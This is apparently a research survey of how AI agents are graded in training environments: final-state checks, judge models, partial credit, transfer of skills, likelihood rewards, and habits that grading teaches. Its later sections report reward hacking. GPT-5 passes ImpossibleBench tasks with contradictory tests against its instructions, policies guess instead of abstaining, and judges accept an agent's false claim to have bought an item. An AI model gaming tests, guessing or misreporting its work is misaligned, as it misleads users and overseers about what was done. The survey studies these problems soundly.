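- An answer: the script compares the agent's reply with a stored string, or looks for that string somewhere in the reply.
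- A page address: the browser must finish on a particular page, such as the product the user asked to see.
- Page content: the script reads part of a page, such as the items in a basket.
- A database record: Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, give the example of the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, where a messaging task counts as complete only when the intended message is in the phone's SMS database.
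- An output file: in a pivot-table task that Barber and Denain describe, the grader compares the finished spreadsheet with a reference solution.

Two benchmarks set the pattern for grading web and desktop tasks. WebArena (2023) hosts its own copies of six kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map, and grades agents mainly by checking answers, page addresses and page content. OSWorld (2024) extended the approach to desktop applications, with 369 tasks that it grades pass or fail based on the computer's final state.

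Some of OSWorld's tasks used live websites, so their checks could break when the sites changed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate implies that the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task.

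Newer environments avoid the problem by cloning the sites. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to OSWorld with 31 self-hosted websites for email, banking, team chat and other services. The setup software loads each site's starting data, and the agent uses the site through a browser. The evaluator then reads the site's final data and any files the agent uploaded.

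### Four runs of one task

Suppose an agent works in a cloned shop and receives the request "Change the delivery address on Anna Keller's order to 14 Mill Road, Leeds LS6 2AB." The task's author has order 1042 in mind and writes this check:

> score = 1 if order 1042 has street "14 Mill Road", city "Leeds" and postcode "LS6 2AB"; otherwise 0

| Run | What the agent did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | Changed the address on order 1042 | 1 |
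| Side effect | Changed the address on order 1042 and also replaced Keller's billing address | 1 |
| Unexpected format | Entered "14 Mill Rd" on order 1042 | 0 |
| Sensible question | Found two open orders for Keller and asked which one she meant | 0 |

The check can't distinguish the first two runs, because it never reads the billing address. It rejects the third, even though the parcel would arrive. In the fourth, an agent that picks an order at random would pass half the time, and one that asks would always fail. If two of eight attempts ask and three of the other six guess correctly, each correct guess gets an advantage of +1.29 under GRPO. Each attempt that asks gets −0.77, the same as a wrong guess.

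Better checks can handle each of these cases. Zhu and colleagues recommend listing every end state a successful run could produce, and checking the parts of the environment that should stay the same as well as those that should change. For the shop, that means accepting common abbreviations and comparing the whole database before and after the run. The task author would then have to exempt legitimate changes, such as the time of the last edit or an automatic confirmation email.

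OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user so that agents can ask questions. The user is a language model that replies using only facts supplied for the task. In one task, the agent prepares a visa document for a program that costs $18,000, but the financial certificate on file shows only $12,000. A good agent stops and asks for a new certificate, but weaker ones submit the incomplete application.

Side effects also occur in practice. OSWorld 2.0 has eight checks for severe side effects, but reports their results separately from the completion score. One agent successfully uploaded a code project but exposed a secret key stored in one of the project's files. Another saw that the computer had 398 MB of disk space left and still downloaded 372 MB of audio. Training only on the completion score would not discourage either action.

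### Measured errors in rule-based checks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the rules in web benchmarks agree with people about whether an agent succeeded. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by agents based on four language models, across five benchmarks. The rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs the experts considered successful, and the experts judged 16.2% of the accepted runs to be failures. When a second expert labelled one set of WebArena runs, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them, so differences of opinion explain only a small part of the gap.

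One WebArena task asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and failed because the rule required only the park's name. The table compares WebArena success rates as measured by the experts, the benchmark's rules and a GPT-4o judge.

| Agent's model | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
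| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules understate Claude's success rate by 24 points but Qwen's by only 4, and they wrongly rank Qwen above GPT-4o. The judge overstates success rates, most of all for Qwen.

These figures, combined with the precision that Lù and colleagues report for each grader, imply that the rules accepted about 54% of successful runs and 9% of failed ones. That gives them a score of 0.45 on J, Rad and colleagues' measure of grader accuracy. The judge accepted about 89% of successes and 24% of failures, for a J of about 0.65. By this measure, the judge would be the better source of rewards for GRPO. For rejection fine-tuning, where the policy imitates accepted runs, the rules look better, because about 21% of the WebArena runs they accepted were failures, compared with 30% for the judge.

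J also doesn't measure whether a policy can exploit the errors. Learning to reply with a bare name to satisfy a strict answer match does little harm, but learning to write a convincing account of a failed run would be worse.

Neither kind of grader replaces a check for side effects, which the experts labelled separately from success. Lù and colleagues also asked a GPT-4o mini judge to flag side effects, but only about 7% of the runs it flagged had any.

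### Credit for doing nothing

Final-state checks are especially unreliable when the right result is no change. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts an unchanged database as success. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent returning only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty agent cannot look up a ticket or apply a rule, so it passes without the skill the tasks are supposed to measure.

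A few other τ-bench tasks check whether the reply contains a piece of database text, so an agent that prints the entire database passes them. WebArena has similar flaws. Some of its checks ignore irrelevant material in an answer, and its judge model accepts an empty reply where the correct answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that such problems inflate scores on WebArena by 1.4 to 5.2%. This is compatible with the finding that its rules are too strict overall, since the same checks can reject many good answers and accept a few bad ones.

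Zhu and colleagues turned these problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and found grading flaws in seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed. These were popular benchmarks, which have probably had more scrutiny than a typical private training task. Before training begins, a developer can catch the worst flaws with little effort by running one agent that does nothing and another that prints everything.

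### Judge models that approve flawed runs

A judge model can read the whole run, so in principle it could accept the abbreviated address and notice the altered billing address. Its main weakness is that it tends to take the agent's account as true. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. A check of the shop's orders would have caught the mistake.

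Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this tendency agreement bias. They tested more than 13 families of models that can read both text and images as judges of web, desktop and robotics tasks. Some judges detected only half of the failed runs, and some wrote reasoning that justified the wrong verdict. The bias appeared across more than 28 ways of setting up the judge, and a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably remove it. One affected judge accepted over 90% of successful runs, so a high score for recognising success can hide the bias.

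Their remedy is to have the model judge in two steps. It first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good run should involve. It then uses that description to assess the actual run. In the cereal example, the description would presumably include placing an order, so the model could compare the run with something besides the agent's own account.

This raised the detection of failures by up to 25 percentage points and overall accuracy by up to 14. When the improved judge gave feedback during a run, task completion rose by 9 points for an agent on VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena with visual tasks, and by 5 points for an agent on OSWorld. Andrade and colleagues used the benchmarks' own scripts as the standard, after correcting errors in the VisualWebArena scripts. The gains in task completion came from guiding agents as they worked, so they don't show how reliable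 the judge would be in training, where the policy would be reinforced for anything the judge wrongly accepted.

### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail check gives the same zero to an agent that does nothing and one that makes a single mistake after an hour of good work. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, so Yuan and colleagues divide each task into an average of 27 checkpoints. The checkpoints all apply to the final state and can be satisfied in any order. Ordinary programs award most of the credit, while a judge model awards 11.5%, mainly for questions such as whether an email suits its context.

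The benchmark's binary score is the share of tasks on which an agent satisfies every checkpoint, and its partial score is the agent's average credit over all tasks. At the benchmark's release in June 2026, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. It therefore earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish.

The partial and binary scores can't be compared because they measure different things. An agent that completes half its tasks and makes no progress on the rest scores 50% on both. An agent that gets 90% of the way through every task has a partial score of 90% and a binary score of zero. The two scores can also rank agents differently: GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% compared with 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% compared with 18.2%).

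Even scores of the same type can be compared only if they were measured under the same conditions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both measures for its own agent, which can type commands as well as use the screen. It used the same Qwen model for the agent, the judge and the simulated user, whereas Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the judge and the simulated user.

When used as a training reward, partial credit can favour a policy that always fails over one that usually succeeds. Suppose an expense claim has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and is useless if the amount is wrong. One policy rushes and always gets everything right except the amount, so it scores 26 ÷ 27, or 0.96. Another checks its work and completes the claim 80% of the time, but otherwise runs out of steps halfway, so it averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Pass-or-fail scoring would give the rushed policy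 0 and the careful one 0.80.

Giving no credit when an essential checkpoint fails, as FrontierCode does with its blockers, would correct this. The checkpoints also have to be sound. Yuan and colleagues warn that a driving route can earn credit on a task that asks for the shortest walking route if the checker looks only at the places along the route. They designed their checkpoints to measure agents rather than train them, and people and other agents tried each task to expose such loopholes.

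### Tasks that suit a final-state check

Final-state checks work best when the task author can specify the result in advance and only one or a few end states are acceptable. This affected which tasks Yuan and colleagues kept in OSWorld 2.0. When a check rejected acceptable work, they loosened it or used a judge if the range of valid outputs was limited. If it wasn't, they made the instructions stricter or dropped the task. Tightening instructions and dropping tasks are reasonable choices for a benchmark, but they leave agents with clearer requests than an employer would usually give.

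The work must also be reversible, at least inside the environment, because every attempt starts with a reset. The reset erases a leaked key or a mistaken payment, so these errors lower the policy's reward only if the grader checks for them.

Finally, the task needs a definite end. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends when the agent delivers it from responsibilities that continue as other people respond and circumstances change. Environment builders can simulate some of this. In ten of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, new messages change the requirements during the run, and six tasks require the agent to consult the user. But the evaluator still checks the state only once, when the agent stops. In the cloned shop, it would give full marks for the new address even if a real courier had already collected the parcel.

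## Whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to other work

Agent benchmarks include little management or legal work, and even in well-covered fields the graders miss many qualities. How much this matters depends on transfer, which occurs when training on one kind of work improves performance on another. If practice at mathematics and code also made agents better at advice and writing, developers could train on whatever was easiest to grade, and verifiability bias would do little harm.

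Evidence that one kind of skill transfers doesn't show that other kinds do. Reasoning learned from mathematics might help with a tax question, and agent skills, such as planning and using tools, might help in unfamiliar software. Training seems less likely to teach standards of quality, such as what makes a memo clear, if no reward depends on them.

### Reasoning

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields. Gains carried over more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

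The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. They fine-tuned some copies on a stronger model's solutions, keeping only those with correct final answers. They trained others by reinforcement learning with GRPO, basing the reward only on the final answer. The table gives average scores on three groups of four benchmarks.

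| Benchmarks | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and code | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Less reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 in place of 51.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Fine-tuning on mathematics seriously damaged performance on tasks outside reasoning, but reinforcement learning on mathematics did not. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the score fell from 69.2 to 42.3 with fine-tuning and rose only slightly, to 70.0, with reinforcement learning.

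Much of the average gain in other reasoning also comes from one benchmark of planning questions, ACPBench, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7 to 65.4. Without ACPBench, the average gain from reinforcement learning would be 9.5 points instead of 20.8. Fine-tuning raised the ACPBench score to 68.6, so part of the increase may come from a raw pretrained model learning how to present an answer.

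Huan and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement learning changed word probabilities less than the other method did, and the words it affected were mostly logical connectives such as "but" and "so". Their measure of internal change supports this explanation less well, because on the tasks that need less reasoning it was almost the same for the two methods (36.9 and 38.2), although their scores were far apart.

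The contrast matters in practice because developers also use RL environments to produce examples for fine-tuning. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer this because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. However, Huan and colleagues only tested fine-tuning on another model's solutions, and fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts might do less harm.

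In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied which fields benefit from training in others. They built Guru, a set of 92,000 checkable examples in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a program does without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one field at a time.

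Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other fields, but they improved little at logic, simulation and table tasks unless the training included them. Even within mathematics and code, training in other fields raised scores less on harder benchmarks than on easier ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning could draw that knowledge out. If they are right, mathematics training should help least with work that people rarely write down, such as handling a difficult client.

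In one comparison of finished models, skill at competition mathematics did not carry over to logic puzzles. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 34.9% for the Guru model of the same size. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and Guru scored 45.2%. Guru had been trained on such puzzles, and familiarity with the answer format may explain part of its lead.

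Training mostly on hard mathematics problems, rather than an unfiltered set, raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Developers routinely discard tasks that the policy solves easily, so they could see similar losses. Training on a mixture of all six fields matched or beat single-field training on each field's benchmarks, but it used six times as many examples.

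### Agent skills

Experiments with agents are less encouraging. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an agent in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a house where the agent moves and uses objects, a science laboratory with similar but harder tasks, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck.

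The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions. It could barely do the shop and laboratory tasks, so they first trained it briefly with reinforcement learning in the shop, then fine-tuned it on examples from the shop, the house and the laboratory. The table gives success rates before and after further reinforcement learning, averaged over late checkpoints. For the training environment, the score after further training is the starting score plus the reported gain.

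| Trained in | House | Shop | Sokoban | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| House | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Shop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| Laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Training greatly improved the agent on the tasks it practised and made it worse on all the others. Training on house tasks lowered the laboratory score more than training on shop tasks or Sokoban did, even though house and laboratory tasks involve handling objects in much the same way.

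The fine-tuning stage affected how well skills survived training on another task. Sokoban training cut shop success from 34.4% to 15.0% without fine-tuning, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The effect reversed for Sokoban, which the fine-tuning examples did not include. Shop training left Sokoban success about the same without fine-tuning (12.5% before, 12.8% after) but lowered it from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. A developer that includes a little of many kinds of work in fine-tuning may therefore protect those kinds while making the omitted ones more fragile. The Sokoban changes are only a few points, so this needs testing on a larger scale.

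Liu and colleagues found that training in environments with more text to read and longer plans reduced performance in other environments less, while realism mattered little. They call this evidence indicative because it comes from only four environments. They tested part of this finding by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as a monitor in the house displaying a shopping page. After training in the shop with such distractions, the agent's success rate in the house was 25.8%, slightly above its starting level, compared with 17.0% after training without them. In the other eight comparisons from the same starting model, the score stayed below its starting level even with the distractions. Having the agent reason step by step also helped it keep its skills.

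Developers of leading agents train much larger models on many environments at once. Cheng and colleagues' results from mixed training suggest that this should reduce the narrowing. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the tasks in a training set to be similar enough to draw on common skills. But all four of Liu and colleagues' environments have automatic graders. If planning skill learned in a shop does not carry over to a box puzzle, it would be rash to assume it carries over to running a project, where other people also have to agree to the plan.

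### Quality in open-ended answers

Models trained on mathematics and models trained on conversation usually differ in both their prompts and their grader. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts, with the same PPO settings. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions with known answers (mostly scientific), or ordinary chat requests. The grader either compared the final answer with a reference or was a reward model that never saw a reference.

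The last two columns of the table show scores from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares each of the trained model's replies with one from an older GPT-4 model. The scores reflect how often the trained model wins, and the AlpacaEval 2 score is adjusted for reply length.

| Prompts | Grader | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
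| Mathematics | Reference answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reference answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a checker improved conversation, but only to about half the AlpacaEval score that chat training reached. More checkable data did not close the gap, since General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3. Changing only the grader on mathematics problems also made little difference, presumably because good answers to such problems differ little except in correctness. To become good at conversation, a model seems to need both open-ended requests and a grader that scores the quality of its replies.

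Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics, was surprisingly strong. Chat training matched mathematics training on MATH500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. It scored lower on the AIME, at 11.7% compared with 14.3%. At least for small models, a developer can get most of the gain in reasoning without an answer key. This weakens the case for favouring checkable tasks, provided the reward model stays reliable under longer training. DeepSeek-AI doubted that reward models would, and limited its own use of them.

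Some of the apparent transfer to conversation may come from the model learning to finish its answers more than to write better ones. Before training, 25.6% of its Arena-Hard replies ran into the length limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. Results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, support this reading. Mathematics training with a checker raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat training raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. Mathematics training also improved this model's mathematics less, so there was less skill to transfer. Even so, the result suggests that checkable tasks add little to conversational quality once a model can hold a conversation.

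Training on checkable tasks can also weaken abilities a model already has. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat and then on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while its Arena-Hard score stayed about the same. Training on web questions instead of mathematics lowered each score by less than a point. The harm therefore depended on how narrow the second stage was.

These scores reflect the preferences of judge models, which may overlap with those of the reward model used in training. Chat training also produced longer replies, but the chat-trained model still led after the researchers adjusted Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting (77.0 compared with 62.8 for mathematics training). A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also ranked it first, but with a smaller lead over mathematics training on AlpacaEval (13.0 points instead of 31.3). Neither benchmark isolates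 creative writing or tests calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The experiments also involve only single replies, so they do not measure whether an agent would exercise good judgment over a long job.

It is hard to tell from frontier models whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to other work, because developers combine several kinds of reward and disclose little about the proportions. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes checkers for code and logic, answer matching for science and mathematics, and a preference-based reward model for tasks without verifiable answers. If such a model writes well, the preference rewards could be more responsible than its training on code. As with code quality, isolating the cause would require training copies of one agent with and without judgment-based tasks.

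### Rewards from a reference answer

Since skill from checkable tasks carries over only partly, developers have an incentive to train on more kinds of work. One way is to extend verifiable rewards to questions that have a known answer but no simple rule for recognising it. For example, an exact-match check rejects "one half" when the answer key lists 0.5, and answers in history or economics can vary much more in wording.

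In model-based matching, a judge model checks whether the policy's answer means the same thing as a reference answer. Whoever wrote the reference has already decided what a good answer is, so the judge only has to compare the two. Guru uses a 1.5-billion-parameter judge for science questions. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, replacing a rule-based checker with model-based matching improved results on science and mathematics tasks by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps.

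Likelihood rewards dispense with the separate judge. VeriFree, the method introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), has the policy write out its reasoning as usual. The training software then puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go, and computes how probable the policy finds it:

> reward = probability of the reference answer, given the question and the policy's reasoning

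Suppose that, after reasoning, the policy has a 30% chance of giving the reference answer. An exact-match checker would score it 1 on about 30% of tries and 0 on the rest. VeriFree scores it 0.3 every time, which is the same on average but less noisy. When a question has only one correct form of answer, the two methods optimize the same objective.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as answers get longer. *RLPR* (2025) uses the average token probability instead. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards with the logarithm of the product. The table shows all three for some made-up answers.

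| Reference answer | Product (VeriFree) | Average (RLPR) | Logarithm of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, each with probability 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 | −0.53 |
| 5 tokens, one of them with probability 0.01 | 0.0066 | 0.72 | −5.03 |
| 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9 | 0.000027 | 0.90 | −10.54 |

In the second row, the policy might have assigned a higher probability to a synonym of one word in the reference than to the word itself. The product falls almost to zero, while the average falls only moderately. *RLPR* adopted the average partly for this reason.

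According to Gupta and Joshi, the RLPR reward agrees well with human labels on general questions. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a model-based matcher and 0.61 for a rule-based checker. But probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and supplying VeriFree with extra equivalent answers helped only slightly. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes a variant based on how probable the reference answer is given the policy's own answer, which allows partial credit for close answers.

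These methods work best where answers are short. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that likelihood rewards did about as well as ordinary pass-or-fail rewards or slightly better. On longer answers, including proofs and replies to general instructions, the plain probability reward produced almost no learning, as expected from the last row of the table. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability worked, but only as well as fine-tuning the model to imitate the reference answers directly.

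The model's reasoning also shrank to almost nothing on these longer tasks. In effect, it had stopped working through the problem and was learning to reproduce the reference answer. When the researchers rewarded longer reasoning or penalised drift from the original model, the model kept reasoning but its performance fell. This kind of reinforcement learning has yet to show an advantage over simple imitation for long answers.

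Dropping the reference and rewarding the policy for producing likely text does not solve the problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for replies to which the original model assigned high probability, given only when the reply also satisfied a checker. The policy learned to repeat itself, because repetition is easy to predict. Average reply length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

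The reference answer supplies the information about what a good answer contains, so someone has to produce one for every task. This is practical for an exam question but much less so for a strategy memo, where several different recommendations could be defensible. A likelihood reward would favour reasoning that leads to the reference memo, even if the model produced a better plan.

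## Habits that automatic grading can teach

An agent that hands in poor work may lack the skill to do better, or it may have the skill but use it to satisfy the grader instead. The second problem is a tendency that more practice with the same grader is likely to strengthen.

Changing an agent's instructions without retraining it helps to distinguish an inability to report problems from a disposition not to report them. If the agent stops rigging its results as soon as the prompt tells it to report problems, it was already able to report them. Showing that training produced the disposition requires training the same starting model on the same tasks with a different grader.

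### Guessing instead of abstaining

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If the policy's best guess has probability p of being right, then:

> expected score of guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
>
> expected score of abstaining = 0

When a grader gives a point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores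 better on average than abstaining. Search tools don't remove the incentive, because an agent that searches and finds nothing also does better by guessing.

GRPO applies this pressure unevenly across questions. In a group of eight with one right guess, six wrong ones and one "I don't know", the right guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the honest reply gets −0.38, the same as a wrong guess. Groups without a right guess have no effect on the policy, and if it guessed birthdays at random, only about 2% of groups would contain a right guess. The push towards guessing therefore comes mostly from questions that the policy sometimes gets right, which are also the ones that developers prefer to train on.

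Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the grader subtracts t ÷ (1 − t) points for each error and still gives 0 for abstaining. The table shows the expected score of an answer at three levels of confidence. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | 30% sure | 60% sure | 95% sure |
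|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

They want the prompt to state the threshold, so that one model can be bold or cautious as the task requires. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, including SWE-bench, give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth uses a judge model and gives partial credit, but it may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

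This is a proof and a review of benchmarks, not a training experiment. The same paper also gives a reason to expect some guessing even if no grader had ever rewarded it. A pretrained model learns to produce plausible text, but it can't infer an arbitrary fact from a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to make up at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

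Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much reinforcement learning adds to models' tendency to answer unanswerable problems. They trained four openly available models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. They then tested the models on problems that can't be solved. In one, the model has to work out how many words a speech should contain from the ideal speaking rate, without knowing how long the speech should last. The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

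Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and to 8% afterwards. The rate fell for all four models on all three test sets. Training clearly made the habit worse, but Qwen already tried to answer 70% of the problems in that set before training.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" scored 1. The same model then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. After ordinary training, it had declined 9% of those factual questions. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model barely changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

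The 99% may overstate what the model learned. All five sets of answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored even higher. The training labels were also imperfect. When two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the altered problems, they judged only 87% to be correct.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A grader can also let the policy answer every question but reward it for admitting how unsure it is. In Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the policy states a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward is:

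> reward = c − (q − c)²

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at the same confidence, but only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.1. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p². Since p² rises with p, the policy also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every penalty for miscalibration has this property. Damani and colleagues warn that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can reward wrong answers. If a policy gives an answer with a 30% chance of being right and honestly states 30% confidence, it earns about −0.31 on average. It would earn 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

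The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The other tasks are six question sets the models had not trained on.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
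|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on the other tasks. On HotpotQA, calibration improved somewhat, but only because accuracy rose. The remaining calibration error of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, which means the model claimed to be almost certain nearly every time.

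The probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answers were a better guide to whether it was right than the confidence it stated. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the model had assigned the higher probability to the correct one 72% of the time. For stated confidence, the figure was 50%, the same as chance. The poor stated confidence looks more like a disposition than a missing skill. However, the right-or-wrong reward never required the model to state a confidence, so that model had no practice at it. The comparison therefore reflects both the change of reward and practice at a new kind of output.

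Other researchers reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that moderate values could cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives full marks for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 18 right and 27 wrong. Before the training, it rarely abstained, and 78% of its answers were wrong. The trained model still answered many questions, but on short questions a model could get full marks from this reward alone by always abstaining, so a developer also needs to give it some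 other reason to answer.

### Satisfying the check instead of the request

Besides answering or abstaining, coding agents can edit files, run programs and sometimes see the tests used to grade them. Some use this access to pass the tests without doing what the prompt asked. This is different from honest work that passes the tests but fails review.

If seven honest attempts at a hard task fail and an eighth passes by a trick, GRPO strongly reinforces the trick. An attempt that correctly reports faulty tests counts as a failure. Training can reinforce a trick only after the policy has produced it, so the danger should be greatest on tasks where shortcuts are easy to find and honest attempts rarely pass.

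*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in SWE-bench and in LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, so that the tests contradict the written request. In one version a single test requires a wrong result, and in another two tests require incompatible results. The agent is instructed to follow the written request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it finds a faulty test. It can pass only by breaking these instructions.

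GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test, it passed only 2.9%. The 54% is stronger evidence than the 76%. An agent might take one wrong test as a sign of what the user really wants, but no interpretation of the request can satisfy two contradictory tests.

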